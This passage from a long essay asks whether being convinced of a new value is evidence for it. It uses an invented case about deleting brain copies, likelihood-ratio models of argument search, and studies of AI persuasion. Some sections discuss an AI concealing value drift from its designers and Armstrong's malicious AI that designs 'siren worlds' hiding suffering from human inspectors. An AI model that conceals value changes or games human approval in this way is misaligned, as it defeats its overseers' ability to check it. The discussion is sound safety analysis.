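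Explicit reasoning succeeds most impressively where its mistakes can be detected. Hunter-gatherers never needed to know how a wing produces lift, but their descendants learned to build aircraft, partly because bad designs crashed. Shah's point therefore supports trusting Mara's reasoning about whether a copy has all its memories, which somebody can test, more than it supports her conclusion that deleting a copy is harmless.

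Another commenter thought Dai had the danger backwards, since reflection can lead almost anywhere and instinct restrains it. Someone might conclude from a grand theory of society that he should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, while still feeling instinctively that killing so many people is wrong. Dai answered that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience and can't be trusted on questions like those about the game. He later suggested that instinct and reasoning check each other, because people feel confused when the two disagree.

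He thought this safeguard could fail in several ways. Both checks can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted, or a person can be so confident in one check that it overrides the other. He suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults may be examples of some people getting past both checks in others. It is also unclear what a person should do when she notices that she is confused about her values.

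For weeks, Mara found the argument plausible but still felt horror at deletion. This conflict between the two checks was a warning. It ended only because the argument wore down her horror, so her present calm isn't independent evidence that the argument is right.

To make reflection safer, Dai proposed that people live in familiar, supportive surroundings and take on new experiences only when they are ready. Shah at first objected that such people would be too far removed from the experiences they were judging. He cited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners until he underwent it himself. Hitchens then quickly changed his mind, although he must already have known that it was very unpleasant. Shah withdrew the objection after Dai pointed out that people in the sheltered setting could also choose to undergo it. Controlling the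 pace of new experiences would help Mara less, because nobody can undergo deletion and then describe it.

### Whether a value can be wrong about itself

Paul Christiano didn't dispute that people behave badly on some inputs, by the standards of the idealised selves they would endorse, or that thinking well about values is much harder than manipulating them, but he asked what the comparison with machine learning added. The problem and its possible remedies seemed to him quite different from those for security flaws in a program. For example, engineers can train a classifier on thousands of doctored pictures with the right labels until it stops making the mistake, but there is no list of correct answers for Mara.

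Dai answered that the comparison had led him to think people judge well only within a small region, and so to expect the problem to be harder to solve. The analogy shows that a system can be excellent on familiar inputs and poor on others, but the size of the region in which classifiers work is little evidence of the size of the region in which people judge well.

Another objection is that it makes no sense to call a person's values wrong. A classifier is wrong when its label differs from the one people would give, or from the truth. A commenter asked what a person's values could differ from, since those values are the standard when the aim is to give people what they value. The values might be inconsistent or keep changing, but those would be different problems.

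Dai's reply was that values may make sense for only some of the possible cases. Mathematicians call something similar a partial function. If *X* is the set of all situations and *D* the part of it that a person's values cover, her values are a function

$$v : D \to \mathbb{R}, \qquad D \subset X$$

that assigns a number to each situation in *D* and to nothing else. If someone presses her about a situation outside *D*, she may well say something, but her answer isn't a report of *v*. Dai thought it would be a mistake to treat such an answer as her real value and then try to bring about as much of it as possible.

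The commenter still objected that every final value is arbitrary, in that nothing further justifies it. He said he would be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random, and that even a random ranking couldn't be wrong by its own standard. Dai answered that some values still seem less arbitrary than others, such as those people learned as children about familiar situations or those with a deep philosophical justification. Random answers about alien cases seemed to him more like a value that someone has because a cosmic ray once hit her brain. He also suggested that people evaluate their mental models of a situation, so if it is too strange for them to model, they have nothing to evaluate.

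Indifference doesn't describe Mara's position well either. Someone who is indifferent between two options will take a penny to choose either one. While Mara was undecided about deletion, she wouldn't have permitted it for a penny.

If Dai is right about partial functions, endorsement may count for even less than the calculation suggests. The calculation assumes that there was already a right answer, which Mara could detect only unreliably. If her values didn't cover deletion, her endorsement settled a question that previously had no answer. Dai hoped that philosophical reasoning could show whether there is a right way to extend values beyond the cases they cover. But that reasoning would also have to be reliable in unfamiliar circumstances, which his own argument puts in doubt.

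People may find out that their values have misfired only after it is too late. If Mara lets someone delete a copy of her brother and sees her mistake ten years afterwards, her ability to identify the mistake did not prevent her from making it. Someone else overlooked this possibility in arguing that either people can never identify the situations in which their values misfire, and the problem is hopeless, or they can, and their complete values are immune.

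### Fast judgements and their origins

Psychology offers support that doesn't depend on an analogy with machines. Dual-process theories explain moral judgements by a mixture of faster and slower mental processes. The psychologist Joshua Greene has used such a theory to argue that values based on duties and prohibitions are less justified than those based on consequences. Butterfill, in *Against Reflective Equilibrium*, sets out a version of the underlying argument step by step:

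1. Faster and slower processes together explain people's ethical judgements.
2. The faster ones are unreliable in unfamiliar situations.
3. So we shouldn't rely on them there.
4. Philosophers rely on them whenever they start from a premise that they haven't inferred from anything else.
5. The scenarios and principles that philosophers discuss are probably unfamiliar.
6. So premises of this kind can't be used in ethical arguments that aim at knowledge.

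The second step relies on a trade-off between speed and flexibility. A fast process can be tuned to be right in familiar cases, but any success beyond them is accidental. Butterfill cites the psychologist Robin Hogarth's advice to trust an intuition only if the person's past experience resembles the present case and came with plenty of feedback. Mara's feelings about copies meet neither condition, whereas an experienced nurse's hunch that a patient is about to get worse meets both.

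This threatens the widely used method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together. Butterfill objects that she isn't justified in starting from uninferred judgements about unfamiliar cases, and that if she uses only judgements about familiar cases, she isn't justified in generalising from them to unfamiliar ones.

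The philosopher Peter Königs suggests that defenders of duties could rely on intuitions about general principles if intuitions about particular cases are less reliable. Butterfill replies that people get feedback on cases and not on principles, and that it is unclear how anyone could show that their experience was representative enough to support a principle.

The fourth step is the easiest to resist. A premise that someone has thought about for years isn't a snap judgement, even if she can't derive it from anything else. And if the argument does work, it counts against nearly everyone's views. It discredits Mara's former horror at deletion, but also the premise that a person survives wherever her memories do and the premise that only consequences matter when people can be copied. It therefore gives Greene's side no special advantage in cases like this. The argument also concerns what can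 support knowledge, and a judgement too weak for that might still shift the odds a little, as endorsement does in the table's unfamiliar column.

Evolutionary debunking arguments are criticisms of values based on where those values came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, introduce them with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. A man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave him a pill designed to make him believe it. The belief may still be true, but he is no longer justified in holding it, because the pill would have had the same effect if the belief were false. Debunkers hold that natural selection shaped our values in a similar way, by favouring those that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not the values were correct.

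Some of these arguments are local and target, for example, the desire for retribution or the tendency to put one's own species first. Others, like those of Joyce and Sharon Street, are global and target moral values as a whole.

Someone could easily make a local argument like "Pattern" against Mara's old horror, but they could also make one against her new view. Dale and Saad consider the possibility that people are biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation that were open to our ancestors. If so, Mara may have come to find deletion harmless because of that bias.

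Dale and Saad call the standing of debunking arguments "extremely controversial". Some critics say that the same reasoning would discredit too many of our other beliefs. When an argument attacks a very large share of what someone believes, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument. People who think that moral facts depend on our attitudes can also reply that nobody finds rules of etiquette suspect because our attitudes produced them, though Dale and Saad doubt that this protects moral views completely. Only the local arguments could show that endorsement gets weaker as circumstances become less familiar. The global arguments can't show this, because if evolution discredits all our moral values, a man's endorsement of his new concern for his mother is as worthless as Mara's view of deletion.

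### New machines, new values

Several technologies have already raised moral questions that nothing had prepared people for. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) mentions the mechanical ventilator, which forced doctors and families to decide when to take a living patient off life support. The contraceptive pill gave women more private and direct control over reproduction than they had ever had.

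Nickel argues that the change in a society's values after such inventions is often less uniform than an exchange of one set of values for another, such as chastity for sexual freedom. Some of it is emergent, meaning that people acquire values for a new activity without giving up old ones. He imagines Jones, a teenager in Sacramento in the 1990s, who discovers the early internet and comes to care about open access and playful company online. Jones's parents don't understand computers, and he had no earlier values on the subject to lose. Change can also be differential, meaning that it differs between groups. Many Black Americans encountered the pill alongside forced sterilisation, in a country where slavery had denied their ancestors control over having children, so an exchange of chastity for sexual freedom doesn't describe their experience.

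These patterns matter for endorsement because they affect whether people notice anything to reflect on. Nickel describes the uncertainty that often accompanies value change as a hazard, since an uncertain person may make wrong decisions or blame the wrong people. But uncertainty is also a warning, and some people change without it. Jones has no previous view of open access to compare with his new one. On social media, people whose values differed only moderately may drift towards opposite extremes, and they don't seem to notice the change at first. This mechanism is disputed, but if it works as described, members of both camps will endorse their new values with equal confidence. Where the camps contradict each other and at most one is right, endorsement accompanies bad changes as often as good ones, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

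Nickel describes how values change and doesn't judge the results. His cases show that new technology raises new moral questions, but not that people usually answer them badly, which is the other half of Dai's claim. Doctors have had decades and many patients to learn from since the first ventilators, whereas Dai fears changes that come too fast for anyone to learn this way.

### When the reasoner is an AI

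An AI system that can follow moral arguments faces a version of Mara's problem, because its training covered a limited range of cases and it may have to extend what it learned to others. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, describes philosophy in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) as the way people extend their own concepts to new cases. For example, someone who asks whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments is working out how to extend moral practices that developed mostly for other cases. Carlsmith thinks such questions may have no objectively correct answer. People might still want an AI to extend their concepts as they would themselves, even though the way they do it is probably complicated, peculiar to human beings and poorly understood. Teaching this to an AI may therefore be more like raising someone in a culture than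 teaching mathematics.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith considers how much it matters if a machine's concepts differ from ours. He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI systems will end up with strange drives and that powerful systems with such drives would be catastrophic. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI may still behave well if the two concepts also agree in the new cases it actually meets. Similarly, two friends can disagree about whether some far-fetched trick would be dishonest and still both be trustworthy.

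How exact an AI's concept needs to be depends on how the AI uses it. Recognising a cat in an unusual photograph takes a less exact idea of a cat than producing the most catlike image possible, because searching for an extreme will expose any small error in the idea. Carlsmith therefore hopes for systems that rule out dishonest actions without trying to maximise honesty. He also argues that the systems of 2025 carried good behaviour over to new situations fairly well, but he still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on machines with alien motives once they are smarter than people.

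*Sharp left turn discourse* argues that watching current models can't settle how a system's motives will change, because the largest shifts in what AI systems know and can do haven't happened yet. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* adds that a system that behaves much as a person would may still develop different values through reflection as it becomes more capable, because machines and people generalise differently. Two identical copies of Tomas disagreed because they read two essays in different orders, but a person and an AI system would also differ in how they generalise from what they read.

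Carlsmith doesn't require an AI to reflect exactly as people do. For many purposes, its starting values and its way of extending them need only produce safe behaviour in the cases that arise, and it can often ask when it is unsure. He makes an exception for manipulation. Whether a subtle influence counts as manipulation may depend on fine details of the concept, and an advanced AI could be influencing the people who are trying to get those details right. So people can't put this question off until better systems can help.

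Debunking arguments are a test case for such systems. Dale and Saad warn that if an AI can respond to these arguments but first encounters them after training, its values may shift in ways its designers never examined. Hiding the arguments wouldn't work for long, because their premises are scattered through any large body of text, and an AI that noticed the gap might conclude that someone had hidden them because they were sound. Training it to accept some of them is also risky, because it might learn to give up values it should keep. For example, it might first reject prejudice against other species and then reject special concern for friends. Asking the AI whether it endorses its new values would help even less than asking Mara, since the AI might have a reason to conceal the change.

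Dale and Saad think it better for an AI to change its values too little than too much. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only if most or all of its members agree. In one proposed test, three copies of the language model GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common sense. The copies read an argument, backed by invented evidence, that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad. Then they vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, not knowing that the person is fictional. If consensus is required, a single vote against would block the killing.

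The protection depends on the members making different mistakes, but three copies of one model may make the same ones whatever roles they play. The parliament also suits only decisions in which doing nothing is fairly safe. Dale and Saad acknowledge that this rules out driving on a motorway.

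## What does being convinced show when the argument was picked from thousands?

Mara's circumstances are unfamiliar in both versions of her story, but in version B she has another reason for doubt. Her persuader used a method we can call argument search. He chose a conclusion, generated many arguments for it, estimated how likely each was to convince her, and sent the one with the best chance. None of these steps required him to find out whether deletion is harmless. If he had wanted her to keep thinking that deletion is killing, he could have followed the same steps and sent her an equally polished argument.

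A language model can write 1,000 short essays in an afternoon, so the hard part is estimating which ones would convince Mara. The persuader might try the arguments on people who resemble her, or study what has changed her mind before.

### Convincing to whom

He has to study Mara in particular because no argument convinces every mind that could read it. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky argues that the power to compel belongs to the minds that process arguments, not to the arguments. A mind is a physical system, so its assent is a physical event, such as a transistor's output going to +3 volts. For any machine that assents to an argument, someone could build a nearly identical one that processes the same argument but rejects it, because a small extra part switches the output to −3 volts at that moment.

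One could also build a machine that accepts a worthless argument. So whether an argument convinces someone depends on the reader as well as the text, and a persuader who wants assent can look for any text the reader will accept, whether or not the argument is sound.

This doesn't make soundness relative, because a proof that there are infinitely many primes is still valid if somebody builds a machine to reject it. It also doesn't show that people differ much from one another, since Yudkowsky is talking about all possible minds and allows that some arguments might convince every human with an intact brain. Even an argument like that could succeed because of a weakness everyone shares, as with the ten copies of Tomas.

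### How many chances the persuader had

Some invented rates illustrate how search affects the evidence. Suppose a randomly chosen argument for a conclusion convinces Mara 2 per cent of the time if the conclusion deserves acceptance, and 0.5 per cent of the time if it doesn't. If she reads one such argument and is convinced, the likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.005 = 4.

Now let the persuader choose from *n* arguments. If each would convince her with probability *p*, independently of the others, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If he can tell which ones would succeed, he sends her one of those whenever it exists. The likelihood ratio of "an argument convinced me" is then

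$$LR(n) = \frac{1-(1-0.02)^n}{1-(1-0.005)^n}$$

| Arguments to choose from | Chance that one convinces her, good conclusion | Chance that one convinces her, bad conclusion | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the conclusion is good, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% | 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 18% | 4.9% | 3.7 | 79% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% | 2.2 | 69% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.3% | 1.007 | 50.2% |

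With 1,000 candidate arguments, he nearly always finds one that works, even for a bad conclusion. Being convinced is then little evidence that the conclusion is right. Mara can't tell from the text how many candidates there were, because a convincing argument reads the same whether it was the only one or was picked from 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the persuader predicts her reactions perfectly. If his predictions were worthless, he would in effect be picking an argument at random, and the ratio would stay at 4 however many arguments he had commissioned. So the better he predicts her reactions, the less her being convinced shows.

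The result also depends on how easy she is to fool. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky compares a curious inquirer, who examines two boxes before writing down which one probably contains a diamond, with a clever arguer hired by one of the boxes' owners. The arguer's conclusion, he says, is evidence only of which owner paid more. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) replies that making a convincing case is hard, and that an arguer with ordinary resources can't make one for many false claims. The formula supports this reply for readers who are hard to fool. If only one bad argument in 100,000 would convince Mara, and the rate for good ones stays at 2 per cent, being convinced by an argument picked from 1,000 still has a likelihood ratio of about 100. As a rule of thumb, being convinced is little evidence once the number of candidates is well above the average number needed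 to find one that would convince her of a bad conclusion. At the original rate of 0.5 per cent, that number is 200. It is probably lower on subjects she isn't equipped to judge.

After a long search, finding an argument that convinces the listener is almost no evidence for the conclusion, but finding none is strong evidence against it. If none of the 1,000 arguments would have convinced her, the ratio is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ / 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or odds of about 4 million to 1 against the conclusion. A persuader who finds none is unlikely to say so, but he may send the best he has. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* treats arguments as draws from a normal distribution and concludes that when a speaker shows only selected ones, a weak argument can rationally move the listener away from the speaker's conclusion. Commenters on another of Yudkowsky's essays proposed comparing an advocate's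 case with the one a skilled advocate could have made if the evidence had been evenly balanced. One of them imagined an advocate who announces his conclusion and is struck by lightning before giving any reasons. The listener should stay at even odds, because she hasn't learned whether he had a good case.

Mara would learn far more by reading all 1,000 arguments. She should expect about 20 of them to convince her if the conclusion is good and about 5 if it is bad. If 20 did, the ratio would be about 380,000 to 1 in favour, and if 5 did, it would be about 3,600 to 1 against. Those figures are much too extreme for real essays, because 1,000 texts written to support one conclusion would repeat each other's ideas and so wouldn't be independent. Even so, the persuader removes a lot of information by sending only one.

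### Allowing for what someone chose to show

Yudkowsky returns to the clever arguer in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* and supposes that the arguer may make only true statements. The arguer is selling a box with a blue stamp, and boxes that contain diamonds are more likely to have such a stamp. The stamp is real evidence, yet it seems wrong that he could make a listener believe anything by choosing which signs to mention. Yudkowsky answers that the listener should update on everything she knows, including the fact that this arguer, given how he selects evidence, chose to mention the stamp.

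His simplest example is a coin that is biased to come up either heads or tails two-thirds of the time, with both biases equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. Yudkowsky says that the probability of a bias towards heads could now be almost anything. Three ways of choosing what to report illustrate the range:

| How the speaker chose what to report | Likelihood ratio for a bias towards heads | Resulting probability |
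|---|---|---|
| He settled on those three tosses before seeing any results | 8 | 89% |
| He names three heads whenever there are at least three | 1.4 | 59% |
| He names every head, so the other seven were tails | 1/16 | 6% |

Mara's persuader is like the speaker who reports three heads whenever he can. Even a coin biased towards tails gives at least three heads in ten tosses 70 per cent of the time, so his report, though true, is weak evidence about the coin's bias.

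People don't seem to make this allowance well, even when they know that something is missing. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students summaries of six legal disputes and asked them how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides' arguments, had sided with the plaintiff. Students who had also read both sides guessed 11.3 on average. Those who had read only the plaintiff's arguments guessed 12.3, and those who had read only the defendant's guessed 9.5, although the instructions said repeatedly that the jurors knew more than they did. The students who read one side were also more confident, giving narrower ranges around their guesses. Yet those who read only the defendant's side were no more accurate than the students who read both, and those who read only the plaintiff's side were less accurate.

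The arguments in that experiment contained no new facts and were easy to anticipate, so the students could have worked out much of the missing side. When Brenner and colleagues asked people to rate the strength of the other side before answering, the bias became much smaller. Mara could try the same remedy, though a father's side of a custody dispute is easier to imagine than the best case against a view of personal identity that is new to her. The students were also predicting other people's votes, and nobody was trying to change what they cared about.

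Economists have asked whether a careful listener could undo the selection altogether. In 1981, Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each published an analysis of sellers who can hide what they know but can't lie about it. Suppose landlords hold energy certificates graded from A to E, which they can show or withhold but can't forge. A landlord with an A will show it. Tenants then infer that a landlord who shows nothing has a B at best, so a landlord with a B does better to show it too, and the same reasoning continues down to E. Economists call this unravelling. In *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021), it leads a researcher who can't commit to holding data back to disclose, in effect, all of it.

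Unravelling works because tenants know that every landlord has a certificate, and they can check any certificate they are shown. Mara doesn't know that the other 999 arguments exist. If she asked, the persuader could claim he had written only one, and she couldn't check.

Even if he were completely open about his method, he would still have some power over her. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in 2011 with their theory of Bayesian persuasion. The sender chooses what investigation to carry out, and the receiver knows how it works, sees the result and updates correctly. He can't change her belief on average, because possible good news has to be balanced by possible bad news. But he can choose an investigation that often moves her just far enough to act as he wishes.

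Argument search can work this way. Suppose Mara starts at 50 per cent and will permit a deletion only if she is at least two-thirds sure that it is harmless. With the rates used above, the persuader could announce that he will have 120 arguments written and send her one if any would convince her. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio just above 2, which is enough to bring her to two-thirds. He will convince her 91 per cent of the time if deletion is harmless and 45 per cent of the time if it isn't, or 68 per cent overall, without any mistake in her reasoning. With a single random argument he would have succeeded about once in 80 attempts. If he announced 1,000, she would know that being convinced meant almost nothing and would refuse. Announcing the number therefore limits how far he can usefully search, whereas a persuader who hides it can search as long as he likes.

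This assumes that Mara can treat "this argument convinced me" as an observation and decide separately how much to believe the conclusion. People find such corrections difficult. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment on sample selection in which participants playing researchers chose what to show much as the theory predicted, but those playing evaluators departed significantly from it. The correction may be even harder for values, because Mara would be using the value that the argument gave her to make it.

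### What kind of argument wins

The likelihood ratios above concern the conclusion. One can also ask how good an argument the search is likely to pick. Suppose the convincingness of an argument to Mara, *C*, is the sum of its soundness, *Q*, and the extent to which it exploits her weaknesses, *W*:

$$C = Q + W$$

Suppose, again for illustration, that *Q* and *W* are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero. The standard deviation, which measures spread, is 1 for soundness and *s* for exploitation, so the standard deviation of *C* is $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. *s* is probably larger on unfamiliar questions, where her judgement has been corrected less.

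The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's convincingness is about $3.24\sqrt{1+s^2}$. For independent normal variables, an excess in the sum divides between them in proportion to their variances, the squares of their standard deviations. A fraction $1/(1+s^2)$ of it comes from soundness and the rest from exploitation. The expected values for the winner are therefore

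$$E[Q] = \frac{3.24}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}, \qquad E[W] = \frac{3.24\,s^2}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

| Spread of exploitation, *s* | Convincingness of the winner | Part due to soundness | Part due to exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 10.25 | 1.02 | 9.22 |

The winner is sounder than an average argument in both cases, so the search has done Mara some good. If the persuader had searched for soundness alone, he would have reached 3.24. But Mara can't see the two parts separately. When *s* is 3, the argument she reads seems ten units better than average but is really about one unit better.

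In this model, once Mara knows exactly how convincing an argument is to her, learning how it was found doesn't change its expected soundness. An argument with a convincingness of 10.25 has an expected soundness of 1.02 whether a persuader searched for it or she came across it by chance. Expected soundness is still higher in Version A, because the argument had already convinced her friend. If *s* is 3 and his weaknesses are unrelated to hers, an argument that both of them find as convincing as the winner has an expected soundness of 1.86. The persuader's argument had to convince only Mara, and he chose it with her in mind. The friend's verdict would raise expected soundness less if he and Mara shared some weaknesses, and not at all if they shared all of them.

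Di Tillio and colleagues show that selection can even help a reader who knows about it. They consider an evaluator who wants to learn an unknown quantity, such as how well a treatment works, and sees only the highest of several noisy readings. If the noise is normal, she learns more from the highest reading than from a random one. If the noise follows an exponential distribution, in which extreme values are more common, she learns less. The difference depends on how tightly the top values cluster. When individual draws have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.35 if the draws are normal and about 1.28 if they are exponential. In the normal case, an evaluator who knows that there were 1,000 readings can subtract the expected boost and get a more precise measurement than a single random reading would give.

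By the same reasoning, Mara could learn a good deal from the best of 1,000 arguments if she could judge its strength precisely and knew how strong the best of 1,000 arguments for a bad conclusion tends to be. The likelihood ratio fell almost to 1 in the earlier calculation because the calculation considered only whether she was convinced, and nearly every long search finds an argument that convinces her. But nobody has enough experience to say how good the best argument for a mistaken view about copies would look.

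### When a few arguments hit a weak spot

How much arguments exploit a reader's weaknesses may not follow a normal distribution, in which very large values are extremely rare. Most arguments might exploit them only a little, while a few overwhelm her. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially as the value grows.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied selection by a score that only approximates what people want, as in the training of language models. They treated the score as the true value plus an independent error, and considered only items that score above some threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has much lighter tails, the expected true value of those items falls back to the ordinary average as the threshold rises, because the highest scores come from enormous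 errors. If the error has light enough tails and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

The change begins to appear if *s* stays at 1 but one argument in 500 happens to hit a weak spot and gains an extra 20 units of convincingness. Among 100 candidates, there is an 18 per cent chance of at least one such argument, and the winner's expected soundness is about 1.5. Among 1,000, the chance is 86 per cent and the expected soundness falls to about 0.6. Without the weak spot, expected soundness would have risen from about 1.8 to 2.3. So a longer search can produce an argument that is both more convincing and less sound. A much longer search would find many such arguments and start choosing the soundest of them, because each gains about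 the same 20 units. With a truly heavy-tailed distribution, it would keep finding stronger hits instead.

It is not known whether human weaknesses are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues tested two programs that score the answers of language models and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails, but that is not evidence about people. They also concede that error and true value are probably not independent in practice. For arguments, this dependence could make the outcome worse than the model suggests. If the best way to exploit a reader is to leave out the qualification that would have made her hesitate, the winning argument may be less sound than one picked at random.

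Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described a similar danger in choosing between possible futures. He imagined a malicious AI that can only design future worlds and show them to people for approval. It would design what he called a siren world, which seems irresistible to anyone who inspects it but hides terrible suffering where the inspectors won't look. He pointed out that even without a malicious AI, a search through all possible worlds for the one inspectors like best might find a siren world by accident, if such worlds are possible. It might also find what he called a marketing world, which hides nothing terrible but was selected for seeming good and may not be good in any other respect. A sincere persuader's search for convincing arguments can go wrong in the same way.

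One remedy discussed in response to Armstrong was to stop at the first acceptable option. If the persuader in the weak-spot example sends the first argument whose convincingness exceeds 3, he will usually need about 50 candidates. Only about one in nine of the arguments that pass this test do so because of the weak spot. The expected soundness of an argument that passes is about 1.6, compared with 0.6 for the most convincing of 1,000. Stopping early helps because ordinary good arguments are far more common than extremely effective ones. Armstrong noted that limiting a search may also mean missing the best options.

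### When the question is about values

Yudkowsky warns that people can misuse all of this as an excuse to ignore any argument they dislike, by saying that somebody filtered it. A person who has long taken sides on a question already knows the best arguments for her side, so a one-sided argument against it gives her no reason to assume her side has further support she hasn't heard. She still has to face the facts in that argument. He advises much more caution for someone hearing about the question for the first time and from only one side. Mara had an opinion about deletion, but she had probably never heard anyone defend it, which puts her closer to the second person.

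She can also inspect the argument itself, and for some arguments this makes the search irrelevant. Suppose a man wants to convince her that 8,051 isn't prime, and he tries hundreds of possible factors before he shows her that 83 × 97 = 8,051. She can do the multiplication herself. If the number were prime, no search would have found such a pair, so it doesn't matter how long he searched.

Moral arguments rarely allow a check like this. Mara can still check the facts and the logic, but a persuader can limit his search to arguments that pass those checks and still choose among their premises. If one of the 1,000 texts starts from the claim that a person survives wherever her memories do, and another starts from the claim that only a loss to someone else can make a death bad, he can send the one whose claim Mara is more likely to accept. She can check that claim only against her own sense that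 it is true, and he chose the text because it was likely to produce that sense.

Search also finds good arguments that everyone had overlooked, which matters at least as much for values as for anything else. The British campaigners against the slave trade circulated a plan of the slave ship *Brookes*, showing it packed with captives, partly because it moved people, and people were right to be moved. Few people have looked for arguments about new questions such as the deletion of copies, so a determined search may turn up something true. A long search only brings the likelihood ratio down towards 1, so it gives Mara no reason to reject the conclusion.

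The last safeguard is to have someone search equally hard on the other side. Yudkowsky describes the theory behind courts as being that two biased advocates are easier to find than one unbiased one, and that between them they have a motive to present all the evidence. He thinks this is almost as good as a single honest inquirer when a question has two possible answers. The model of soundness and exploitation supports this if the distributions are normal. Suppose *s* is 1 and the arguments for the right side are on average one unit sounder than those for the wrong side. If Mara compares one random argument from each side, the right side seems more convincing about 69 per cent of the time. If she compares the best of 1,000 from each, this rises to more than 90 per cent, because the search boosts both sides equally and the best arguments vary less.

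Moral questions may have more than two sides. For example, deleting a copy might be wrong only without the copy's consent, or only once its experiences have diverged from the original's. Two advocates, one arguing that deletion is harmless and the other that it is killing, have no motive to mention either view. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about deep problems in general.

Equal search is fair only if Mara's weaknesses are also balanced. Suppose that *s* is 3 for arguments that deletion is harmless, perhaps because believing them would be convenient for her, and 1 for arguments that it is killing. The most convincing of 1,000 arguments then scores about 10.2 on the first side and about 5.6 on the second, even if the second side's arguments are a full unit sounder on average. The less sound side wins almost every time, although the advocates searched equally hard. Mara has no settled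 cases about copies from which to learn that she leans one way.

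## How far do arguments move people's values in experiments?

The rates at which arguments convinced Mara were invented, but researchers have measured how much real people change their views when given an argument. Some of the recent experiments are very large. Most of the experiments concern policies, donations or particular dilemmas, so inferring anything about values from them takes care.

People sometimes change their answers even when no one has tried to persuade them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports an experiment in which more than 400 people chose, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. On average, people gave a different answer to the same comparison about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. So if someone changes her answer after hearing an argument, the argument may not be the cause. Experimenters therefore add a control group that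 hears no argument. Random changes should be about equally common in both groups, so any remaining difference between the averages is due to the argument, though this doesn't show which individuals it moved.

### Political opinions and a pound for charity

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. They were not told whether the persuader was human. The control group instead chatted with a language model about a neutral topic.

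The human persuaders were skilled and well supported. All were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the ten positions themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Many later returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the position, compared with the control group |
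|---|---|
| People recruited at random | 4.7 points |
| Professional charity fundraisers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| Language models | About 13 points |

Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. Some of those who switched sides would probably have done so anyway, as the kidney experiment suggests.

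Most of the effect faded. Among the 2,782 participants who rated the positions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't planned this follow-up when they registered the experiments. If the follow-up result is right, about a seventh of the AI's effect lasted long enough that it might count as a change in values.

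Even that seventh may not reflect any change in values. A person can come to support a policy because she has learned something about its effects, while caring about the same things as before. This is the more likely explanation, because the AI had instructions to persuade by supplying information. Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, open questions or the other person's values than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

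The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People talked either to an AI or to one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had collected money for Save the Children for seven years, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later they received another £1, and neither effect was detectable. Donating money is better evidence of concern than moving a slider, but these donors needn't have acquired a new concern. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, and someone who already cared about children could give more after hearing this, just as Ines started walking by the marsh once she learned that it was quiet.

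### More claims, true or false

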